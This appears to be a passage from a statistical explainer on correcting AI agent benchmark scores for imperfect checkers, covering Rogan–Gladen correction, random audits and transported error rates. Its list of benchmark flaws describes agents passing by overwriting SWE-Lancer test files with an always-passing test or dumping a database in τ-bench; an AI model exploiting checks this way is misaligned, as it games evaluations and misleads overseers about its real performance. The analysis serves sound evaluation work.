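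Lee and colleagues tested their interval on simulated judges with 1,000 attempts and 200 labels. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true success rates, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few of those rates. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, reached a similar conclusion from nearly a million simulated medical datasets. The older intervals they tried contained the true prevalence too rarely, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval contained it as often as it should.

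A corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few labels, as a medical example shows. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, estimated how common HIV was among pregnant women in an East African survey. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

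About four-fifths of that variance comes from the 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and −1% if two had. Benchmarks that few agents can solve have the same problem, because most attempts are real failures and a small error in the estimated specificity can outweigh the few successes.

The developer can reduce the uncertainty by choosing which kind of case to label more. Lee and colleagues show that when the checker is fairly accurate, the best split is approximately

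m₀ = (1/p − 1)·√κ·m₁, where κ = (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se).

A kind of attempt should get more labels the more common it is and the more often the checker gets it wrong. To get a first estimate of κ, they suggest labelling about ten successes and ten failures. For the hotel checker, the rule divides 200 labels into 130 successes and 70 failures, which reduces the standard error from 4.0 points to 3.8. The gain is small because an even split was already close to the best one.

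The rule is hard to follow because a developer doesn't know which attempts are real successes before labelling them. The developer could find more successes by labelling mostly attempts that the checker passed, but this would inflate the measured sensitivity unless the developer reweighted the results, as in the medical studies of verification bias.

### When the checker is barely better than chance

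The variance formula divides by the square of Se + Sp − 1, so uncertainty grows quickly as the checker gets worse. Suppose an agent really succeeds in 60% of 1,000 attempts, and the developer has 100 labels of each kind:

| Sensitivity and specificity (both) | Scores of a hopeless and a perfect agent | 95% margin of the corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% and 95% | ±5 points |
| 85% | 15% and 85% | ±8 points |
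| 75% | 25% and 75% | ±14 points |
| 65% | 35% and 65% | ±25 points |
| 55% | 45% and 55% | ±77 points |

With the checker in the last row, the expected scores of all possible agents fall within a ten-point range. The correction expands that range to a hundred points, which also multiplies the random error by ten. When Se + Sp equals 1, all agents have the same expected score and the formula divides by zero.

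Fiedler applied the correction to Gemma's biology answers, where the two AI judges had Youden's indices of only 0.09 and 0.18. The resulting intervals covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

Correcting a score can also make it less accurate on average, as Greiner showed for disease surveys in 2003. The hotel checker's errors cancel out when an agent's true success rate is 40%, so correcting the raw score there only adds noise. At a true rate of 45%, the raw score is typically off by about 2 points, mostly from chance, and the corrected score by nearly 4. At 66.7%, the raw score is 6.7 points too low, and the correction is clearly worthwhile. The corrected interval is still useful near 40%, because the developer doesn't know in advance that the errors cancel.

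Anyone who can label 200 attempts could instead ignore the checker and report the share of those attempts that succeeded. If they are a random sample of the hotel agent's attempts, the standard error is 3.3 points, lower than the corrected score's 4.0. Lee and colleagues calculated that a checker with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least 85%, even if it can judge unlimited attempts. When both are 90%, the corrected score is more precise than labels alone for true success rates between 17% and 83%.

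None of the seven AI judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, met this standard. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The comparison is somewhat unfair to checkers, because *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference, another way of combining labels and verdicts, has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen.

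The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that a developer can reuse the labels. Sensitivity is measured on real successes and specificity on real failures, so the calibration set doesn't need the same success rate as the new attempts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with calibration sets that were 30% to 70% positive and a test set that was about 51% positive. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method was off by 14 points at both extremes, although it needed far fewer labels when the rates matched. Reusing labels requires the checker to have the same error rates on the new agent's attempts, which often isn't true.

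### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

The estimator gives a negative success rate when the observed score is below 1 − Sp, and a rate above 100% when the score is above Se. For the hotel checker, these limits are 10% and 85%. According to Flor and colleagues, researchers usually replace such results with 0% or 100%.

Chance can produce an impossible estimate. An agent that really succeeds in 98% of its attempts has an expected score of 83.5% under the hotel checker. In 100 attempts, it has about a 30% chance of scoring above 85%, which would put the corrected estimate above 100%. In that case, 100% is a reasonable estimate.

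Wrong error rates can also make the estimate impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate means no true rate could have produced the observed rate with the sensitivity and specificity used, so the validation data may not apply to the new cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, three of the four corrected rates were negative. The estimate of the judge's specificity there used only three labelled titles, so one different verdict would have changed it by 33 percentage points.

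Rounding −20% up to 0% hides evidence of a problem. A developer should also report the unrounded estimate, and check the calibration set for problems if the impossible value is too far out of range to be due to chance. Flor and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method that starts with a range of plausible values for all three rates and can't produce an impossible estimate. It was slightly more accurate than the rounded Rogan–Gladen estimate, but a developer who uses it won't see this kind of conflict without checking for it.

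### Measuring the error rates

The best calibration set is a random sample of the agent's own attempts, labelled by experts who haven't seen the checker's verdict. Studies often fall short of this. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. That bias would make both error rates look too low.

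*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, which measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 pairs of comments, had a different limitation. It assumed that the same error rates applied to pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested. It estimated uncertainty by simulation, drawing a new sample of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times and applying the formula to each draw. This method is useful when cases come in groups, since comments on the same paper are not independent, and neither are several attempts at the same task.

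A cheaper option is to use attempts whose outcome is known in advance, since no expert has to label them. The checker should pass a recorded human solution and fail an agent that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues included both ideas in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark developers. It recommends an "oracle solver", a program that carries out a known solution to show that the task can be solved. This is a good way to catch a broken environment. In OSWorld, for example, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

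Agents that do no useful work exposed problems in the other direction:

- In τ-bench, the do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks as well as 38% of the airline tasks, all of them impossible requests that an agent should refuse.
- Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks only looked for certain text in the reply. An agent could pass them by printing the entire database.
- WebArena's AI judge accepted an empty reply on tasks with no valid answer.
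- In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The 38% is not a false-positive rate that applies to every agent, because the rate depends on how an agent fails. An agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the same airline tasks, so using 38% in the formula would make its corrected success rate negative. An agent that does nothing passes on every impossible request and fails on every other task. An agent that attempts a task and fails will often change the database incorrectly, and the checker rejects those changes even when the request was impossible. The checker's specificity for such failures may therefore be much higher than 62%.

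More often, easy cases make a checker look more accurate than it is. Suppose the hotel checker passes every replay of the recorded solution and fails every agent that does nothing. Its sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 100%, so the formula leaves the score at 60%, although the true rate is 66.7%. The replays include none of the unusual but valid routes that the checker rejects, and the do-nothing attempts include no near misses, such as an agent that cancels the right booking and then a second one by mistake.

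The original human repairs in SWE-bench pass its tests by design, so they can't reveal tests that are so narrow they reject other correct repairs. Slightly wrong solutions are a harder and more useful test of a checker. For example, Xiao and Cai wrote replies for TheAgentCompany that had the right totals but the wrong verdict on the budget.

### Human patches as known successes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2026 that used human solutions to measure the error rate of human reviewers. METR was testing whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects it was written for. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and decided whether they would accept each patch or request changes.

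The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told which ones they were. All of these had been accepted into their projects years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 points lower than their scores from the benchmark's tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

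Dividing by 0.68 is the same as using the Rogan–Gladen estimator with a specificity (Sp) of 1, which reduces the formula to θ = p/Se. Here the maintainer is the checker, a real success is a patch that deserves to be accepted, and the human patches give a sensitivity (Se) of 0.68.

METR has no known failures from which to measure specificity. If the maintainers wrongly accept 5% of the patches they should reject, the estimate in the example falls from 50% to (0.34 − 0.05)/(0.68 − 0.05) = 46%. Correcting for such mistakes would widen the gap between maintainers and tests, so assuming there are none doesn't bias the result toward METR's conclusion.

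The 68% is less secure because it comes from only 47 patches. It is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The two published gaps imply an average gap of about 15 points if the true rate is 54% and 29 points if it is 80%. Maintainers are stricter than the tests across this range, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its published standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

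Human patches may also not be a fair standard for AI patches. Maintainers may have recognised some of them, which would have inflated the 68%. Standards may also have changed since the projects accepted them, in which case some rejections were correct and the true sensitivity is above 68%. These two problems would bias the corrected scores in opposite directions.

Maintainers also reject working code that is badly written or ignores the project's conventions, so the gap includes more than the benchmark's false positives. METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

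### One in 27 and 59%

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a failure. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch on one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found material defects in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI examined only the 138 that o3 often failed, and its reviewers found narrow or wide tests in 75 of them. If the other 362 tasks had no such defects, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 15%. METR's one in 27 would be compatible with a rate of up to 19% even if it had chosen its tasks at random. Its sample wasn't random, since the patches came from a pilot and a later check, and none came from projects like pylint or SymPy, where OpenAI found its main examples.

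The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a good solution, while METR counted tasks whose tests had actually rejected one.

### Percentages of what?

The same two error percentages can give different corrections depending on their denominators. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes how Datacurve audited the verdicts of SWE-Bench Pro and its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch really worked. The article reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

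"Rejected correct implementations 24% of the time" sounds like a share of the correct solutions. It could also mean that 24% of all attempts were correct solutions that the tests rejected. For an observed score of 50%, the two readings give:

| Meaning of 8.5% and 24% | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of wrong and of correct solutions | (0.50 − 0.085) / (0.76 − 0.085) | 61.5% |
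| Shares of all attempts | 0.50 − 0.085 + 0.24 | 65.5% |

On the first reading, the figures are 1 − Sp and 1 − Se, and the developer can use them directly in the Rogan–Gladen formula. On the second reading, they are counts of errors, so the developer subtracts the false passes and adds the missed successes.

The second reading is almost certainly right, despite the article's wording, because VentureBeat also reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. As shares of all attempts, the two figures add up to 32.5%, which is about a third. If the tests had instead wrongly accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and wrongly rejected 24% of correct ones, the overall error rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%.

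This makes the figures harder to reuse, because shares of all attempts depend on how often the audited agents succeeded. If the tests passed half of the audited attempts, 41.5% of all attempts were successes that passed and 24% were successes that failed. Sensitivity would then be 41.5/65.5, or 63%, and specificity would be 26/34.5, or 75%. These are much worse than the 76% and 91.5% that the first reading gives.

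The audit warrants caution. Datacurve benefits if a rival benchmark looks unreliable, and the audit treated an AI judge's verdicts as the truth. The judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests, so it doesn't overturn verdicts on every benchmark. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes those tests as hand-written to check a program's observable behaviour, and a judge may be more likely to agree with tests of that kind. The 900 attempts on each benchmark also cover only 30 tasks, so a few badly broken tasks could have a large effect on the rates.

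*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another audit, examined 100 random tasks and found that the most common problem was tests that were too lenient. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. This audit counted defective tasks, while Datacurve counted wrong verdicts, so lenient tests can be the most common defect even if most wrong verdicts are rejections of good work.

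Scores on SWE-Bench Pro itself are a check on Datacurve's figures. On the first reading, sensitivity is exactly 76%. If instead 24% of all attempts were correct solutions that the tests rejected, sensitivity is at most 76%, and only that high if every attempt was correct. Yet the leading model had scored 80.3% by July 2026, so its Rogan–Gladen estimate is above 100% on either reading. With 731 tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the AI judge approved too many of the patches that the tests rejected, or the 30 tasks were unusually bad, or the tests reject a smaller share of correct solutions from the leading model than from the models in the audit.

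## When error rates measured on one agent do not hold for another

If SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject fewer correct solutions from the newest models than from the models Datacurve audited, Datacurve's error rates give the wrong correction for the newest models. Any correction that uses error rates measured on other attempts has this risk. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows agents to have different success rates, but it assumes that the checker has the same sensitivity and specificity for all of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* calls this assumption "confusion-matrix stability". Lee and colleagues justify it on the grounds that developers usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both sets of answers. But the same judge can still have different error rates on the two sets, because its error rates also depend on the answers it judges.

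### Spectrum effects

In medicine, a test's accuracy varies with the patients who take it, which doctors call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent a test. For example, a pregnancy test would seem very accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or there with a pregnant friend. It would be less accurate in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

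Many conditions lie on a continuum, and a test is most likely to misclassify people near the cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many of the people tested are near that point. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, and specificity depends on which other conditions the patients without it have. In a study of 1,781 women, Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, found that age, infection with human papillomavirus and the study setting each affected the sensitivity or specificity of the cervical smear test.

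Failures also range from obvious ones to near misses. A weak agent might never open the hotel's booking system, which any checker should detect. A strong agent is more likely to cancel the right booking but get the refund slightly wrong. The same checker could then have high specificity for the weak agent and low specificity for the strong agent.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three AI judges on patches from 35 coding agents that had all attempted the same 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges read each patch without running the tests. For all three, the chance of accepting a patch depended on which agent wrote it, even among patches for the same task with the same test result. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents. A later check with eight configurations of another coding system, OpenHands, showed the same trend on the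 same tasks. Similarly, some reviews of medical tests have found that specificity falls as a disease becomes more common.

However, the tests reject some good patches, and the share of recorded failures that are really successes rises as agents improve. So some of the patches that the judges seemed to accept wrongly may have been correct. A human review of the patches, which would help settle this, is still pending.

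A judge's error rates can also differ between agents because the agents solve different tasks. A judge that treats every agent alike on each task can still have lower sensitivity for an agent that succeeds mostly on tasks where success is hard to recognise. Hiding the agent's name from the judge doesn't prevent this.

### Long trajectories

The largest differences in the published evidence concern the length of the attempt. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, report how often three AI judges recognised real successes in AgentRewardBench, the collection of expert-labelled web trajectories by Lù and colleagues:

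| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Correcting one agent's score with judge error rates measured on the other three agents gave scores that ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. AER is an older judge design that reads the agent's thoughts and actions together with the final page. The longest third of attempts includes ones that ran out of steps.

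These figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun, and they don't show that length causes the drop, because long attempts may come from harder tasks. The sensitivities for long attempts also probably rest on few successes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts 707 AgentRewardBench trajectories that exceeded the step budget. Annotators had labelled 94% of them as failures, leaving about 42 successes.

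With so few successes, a small number of labelling mistakes would matter. If the annotators had wrongly labelled 2% of the long failures as successes, about 13 of those 42 successes would be false, and a judge that rightly rejected all 13 would appear to miss about 30% of long successes. An expert rechecked 30 shorter trajectories labelled as successes and found that 8 were failures. Label errors could therefore explain part of the drop in sensitivity, but probably not all of it, because the drop is between 40 and 66 points.

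Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict can widen the difference in sensitivity between short and long attempts, because voting favors the verdict the judge gives more often, even when it is wrong. If GPT-4o's repeated verdicts erred independently, three votes would raise its sensitivity on short attempts from 88% to 96% and lower it on long ones from 36% to 30%.

Developers sometimes guard against changes in a judge by regularly rerunning it on a fixed set of labelled attempts. As Li points out, this can detect a change in the judge but not in the attempts it judges, because the fixed set contains none of the new agent's work.

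### The transport bias

Using error rates from one group of agents to correct another agent's score is called transporting them. Let Se₀ and Sp₀ be the sensitivity and specificity measured on the calibration set, and let Seₐ and Spₐ be the checker's actual rates for agent a, whose true success rate is θ. Ameur and colleagues show that with enough data, the corrected score approaches θ + B, where

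B = [θ(Seₐ − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Spₐ)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1).

The first term in the numerator is the error from sensitivity. If the checker misses a larger share of this agent's successes than it did on the calibration set, the term is negative and the corrected score is too low. The term is multiplied by θ because only real successes can be missed, so it matters most for strong agents. The second term is the error from specificity, which matters most for weak agents. It is positive if the checker passes a larger share of this agent's failures than it did on the calibration set. The denominator is Youden's index from the calibration set. Since it is below 1 for any imperfect checker, dividing by it makes the error larger.

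Suppose the hotel checker passes 90% of successful short attempts but only 50% of successful long ones. In the calibration set, which came from an old agent, one success in eight was long, so the overall sensitivity was 85%. A new agent double-checks everything, and five of its eight successes are long, so the sensitivity falls to 65%. The specificity is 90% for both agents.

| | Old agent | New agent |
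|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 65% |
| Observed score | 55% | 48.5% |
| Score corrected with the old agent's rates | 60% | 51.3% |

The formula gives B = 0.70 × (0.65 − 0.85) / 0.75 = −0.187, which is exactly the new agent's error. The new agent is 10 points better but appears 8.7 points worse after the correction. The correction brought its score slightly closer to the truth but widened the false gap between the agents, which was 6.5 points in the raw scores. In general, transported rates reverse the order of two agents when the difference in their biases favours the weaker agent by more than the better agent's true lead.

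The two terms can also offset each other, as in a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when studied in hospital patients with clear infections and unrelated controls. In the general population, where 10% have an infection, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. The test would be positive for 14.4% of that population, and correcting this figure with the hospital rates would give an estimated prevalence of 12.1%, only 2.1 points too high. The error is small because the test misses more infections than the hospital rates predict but also gives more false positives.

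### Sharing a calibration set

Reusing one set of labels for several models saves a lot of work, but Fiedler recommends estimating Youden's index separately for each model. Sharing labels is defensible only if the index is reasonably high for every model and nearly the same across models.

Neither condition holds for the MMLU-Pro biology questions, on which both judges wrongly scored Gemma below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores using labels for Qwen's answers alone increased Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 points with the other.

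On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically level, and the difference in Youden's index between them was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. When two models are close, a difference in Youden's index too small to detect in the labels can still produce a false result.

A developer also has to label some of a new model's answers to estimate its Youden's index, which reduces the work saved by sharing labels. Fiedler suggests that developers can share labels in later evaluations once they have shown that the index is stable, but this applies only to the models they have checked.

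Li's coding agents provide a test on successive versions of real systems. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Part of this increase is probably noise that the correction amplified because some judges were very weak. In about a quarter of the resampled datasets, a judge did no better than chance on at least one old version. Even so, the result shows that calibrating a judge once and reusing it for every release can be risky.

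### Auditing a random share of attempts

A safer approach is to spend the human labels on the agent under evaluation. It has four steps:

1. The agent attempts all the tasks, and the checker judges every attempt.
2. The developer decides at random which attempts to send to human reviewers, using probabilities fixed in advance. Every attempt must have some chance of review.
3. A simple model predicts the outcome of every attempt from the checker's verdict and, if useful, from other features such as length.
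4. The developer averages the predictions, then corrects the average by the errors found in the reviewed attempts.

The simplest version, called prediction-powered inference, uses the checker's verdict as the prediction and does not use the checker's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the new hotel agent makes 1,000 attempts, the checker passes 485 of them, and each attempt has a 20% chance of review. On average, the reviewers see 97 passes, of which 6 were actually failures, and 103 recorded failures, of which 49 were actually successes. Among the reviewed attempts, the checker therefore wrongly failed 43 more than it wrongly passed. Each reviewed attempt represents five, so the estimate is 485 + 5 × 43 = 700 successes, which is the true number.

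Augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW, extends this to any prediction and to unequal chances of review. For attempt i, let mᵢ be the predicted chance of success, φᵢ the probability of review and Yᵢ the true outcome (1 or 0). Rᵢ is 1 if reviewers saw the attempt and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ) ].

An attempt that nobody reviewed contributes only its prediction. A reviewed attempt also contributes its prediction error, multiplied by the number of attempts it represents. On average, these corrections cancel the errors in the predictions, even if the prediction model is bad. For example, suppose the developer uses predictions that fit the old agent, 93% for a pass and 20% for a recorded failure. The predictions add up to only 554 successes, but the corrections from the reviewed attempts add 146, so the total is again 700. The prediction for an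 attempt must not use that attempt's own label, so in practice the developer fits the model on the other attempts.

Better predictions reduce the random error. In this example, using the raw verdicts as predictions gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, while predictions fitted to the new agent give 2.9. Ignoring the checker and reporting the success rate among 200 randomly reviewed attempts gives 3.2, so using the raw verdicts makes the estimate less precise. A variant called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the verdicts by a factor that reflects how informative they are, which is zero for a useless checker. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for pass-or-fail outcomes, PPI++ with the best factor is as precise in large samples as any such estimator can be.

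The developer can gain a little more precision by reviewing uncertain cases more often. A pass for the new agent is right 94% of the time, but a recorded failure is right only about half the time. Ameur and colleagues show that the chance of review should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)), with a fixed minimum, where m is the probability that the agent succeeded given the checker's verdict. Here that means reviewing about 13% of the passes and 27% of the recorded failures, which lowers the standard error to 2.7 points. They suggest reviewing a small random sample first to find out where the checker is uncertain.

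*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, used a similar design to recheck its AI judge. An expert labelled 100 new trajectories that had failed a mechanical check, half of which the judge had flagged as violations. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the 50 unflagged trajectories. When the results were reweighted to the original proportions of flagged and unflagged trajectories, the judge's specificity was 90.5%. Its sensitivity was 100% in this sample, but unflagged trajectories were far more common in the full set, so the result is also compatible with a true sensitivity of only about 82%.

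### What the labels have to share with the new agent

Random audits and the Rogan–Gladen estimator respond differently to changes between the labelled attempts and the new ones:

| Where the labels come from | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents, with a different success rate but the same checker error rates | unbiased with enough labels | biased |
| Other agents, with different checker error rates | usually biased | usually biased |
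| A random sample of the new agent's own attempts | unbiased with enough labels | unbiased, usually more precise |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because they consider the first case, where labels collected in advance have a different success rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* considers the last case and leaves changes between the two sets to future work, so the two papers' different recommendations don't contradict each other. Fiedler also proves that when prediction-powered inference must use labels from another model and correct for a different success rate, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, including its division by Youden's index.

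Auditing the agent's own attempts doesn't make a weak judge useful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, using human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. PPI++ produced 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide, so the judges added little or nothing.

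Judges usually help even less when the goal is to compare two versions of an agent. Both versions tend to solve the same tasks, and only the tasks on which they differ show which is better. Let r be the correlation between the two versions' outcomes on the same tasks. Li shows that if the judge's errors on the two versions are unrelated, its benefit is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.6, a judge that is as useful as 50% more labels for measuring one version is only as useful as 20% more for comparing two. In Li's data, adding the judges to reviewers' labels on 80 tasks narrowed the intervals by only 5%.

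### How random audits performed in simulation

Ameur and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated agents whose trajectories differed, and repeated the experiment 250 times:

| Method | Largest bias | Average error | Runs with the correct full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transported correction | 24.5 points | 16.8 points | 0 of 250 |
| Random audit, equal chances of review | under 0.3 points | 2.3 points | most |
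| Random audit, more reviews of uncertain cases | under 0.3 points | 2.1 points | most |

The transported correction used the exact average error rates for the calibration population, so more labels from that population wouldn't have helped. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, while the intervals from the two audits contained it 93.9% and 95.0% of the time.

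The benchmark is semi-synthetic, so these numbers don't measure how badly transported corrections fail in practice. The simulated judge's errors were designed to depend on the trajectory, and the agents' trajectories differed enough to reverse the ranking, so all 250 repetitions of the experiment produced the same kind of mistake. The simulation also treats the reviewers as always right. If real reviewers make mistakes, an audit estimates the success rate they would have reported after reading every attempt. Ameur and colleagues say that tests with real agents and live judges are still needed.

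Another approach in the paper is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory. In principle, this works because an agent's long attempts are then corrected using the error rates for long attempts. But sorting attempts by length, task type and number of tool calls produced 48 groups, and the groups covered by 600 calibration labels contained only 21% of the new agent's attempts. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points for an audit of 12% of the new attempts. The paper doesn't give the number of new attempts, so these results don't show which method needs fewer labels.

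If some kinds of attempt have no calibration labels, the developer can report a range for the success rate. In one example, 20% of an agent's attempts were of these kinds, and successes among the other 80% amounted to 44.5% of all attempts. The success rate must lie between 44.5%, if the 20% all failed, and 64.5%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts to all attempts gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

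### Judges with bounded error rates

A developer may have only a rough idea of a judge's error rates. In the hotel example, suppose experience with several agents suggests a sensitivity between 60% and 90% and a specificity between 85% and 95%. For the new agent's observed score of 48.5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives success rates from 45% to 79%. This range contains the true 70%, but it is too wide to show whether the new agent is better than the old one.

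*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with a small number of labels. Its method looks for the success rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit the labelled and unlabelled results together, while keeping the judge's error rates within the limits. By default, the limits are calculated from the labels, and more labels make them narrower. If a judge was right about 18 of 20 labelled cases of one kind, for example, the method allows its accuracy on that kind to be anywhere from about 78% to 94%.

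The limits prevent a few unusual labels from producing an implausible error rate, which reduces random error. But if the true rate is outside the limits, they introduce a bias that more data won't remove unless the limits change. The method is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. On tests of toxic-comment classification and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

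These gains apply to labels from the model under evaluation, not from another model. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work. A developer could set the limits using older agents, but would then need a reason to believe that the new agent's rates fall within them. If a judge's sensitivity dropped from 88% to 36% on longer attempts, it would be outside most reasonable limits.

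### Rank sets and repeated checks

Even unbiased scores are often too uncertain to put agents in a single order. A leaderboard can instead give each agent a rank set, which contains every position the evidence allows. Suppose four agents have these intervals, which are wide enough that all four are likely to be right at the same time:

| Agent | Success rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70–78% | 1–2 |
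| B | 64–73% | 1–3 |
| C | 60–68% | 2–3 |
| D | 40–50% | 4 |

A is certainly above C and D because its whole interval is above theirs, but B might be better than A. In 1,000 simulations by Ameur and colleagues, rank sets of this kind always contained every agent's true rank. Ranking the agents by the midpoints of the same intervals never gave the correct order, because the simulations shifted the midpoints by 2.5 points by design.

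The intervals also have to account for related tasks. Ten programming tasks from one project may all favour the same agent, so they provide less evidence than ten tasks from different projects. In a simulation with eight equally good agents and 400 tasks from 40 projects, treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false claim of superiority 18.8% of the time. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

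An audit can also mislead if the developer checks the results after every few reviews and stops as soon as they look decisive. An ordinary 95% interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true success rate at each check, so the chance of at least one miss grows with more checks. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after each of 3,000 attempts, every interval contained the true success rate in only 53.5% of the simulated audits.

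A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per check, designed so that all of them contain the true value with 95% probability. It succeeded in 99.5% of the same audits. Its intervals are wider, but the developer can stop at any time. The guarantee applies to one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. If the developer updates the agent during the audit, the earlier reviews describe a different agent, and the developer has to start a new sequence.

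## Combining several checkers when none can be trusted

Random audits work because people supply trusted verdicts on some of the agent's own attempts. Sometimes nobody can do this, because experts are unavailable or find the work hard to judge. The developer may still have several imperfect checkers, such as a test suite and a few AI judges. Medicine has methods for combining imperfect tests, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the tests' mistakes.

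### Fixed rules

A composite reference standard combines several verdicts by a rule fixed in advance. Suppose a test suite has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and an AI judge has 0.70 and 0.90. Under an "either passes" rule, an attempt fails only if both checkers fail it. If their mistakes are independent, both reject 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the real successes, so the combined sensitivity is 0.94. Both also have to reject a real failure, which happens 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. A "both pass" rule has the opposite effect:

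| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score of an agent that succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Judge alone | 0.70 | 0.90 | 46% |
| Either passes | 0.94 | 0.855 | 62% |
| Both pass | 0.56 | 0.995 | 34% |

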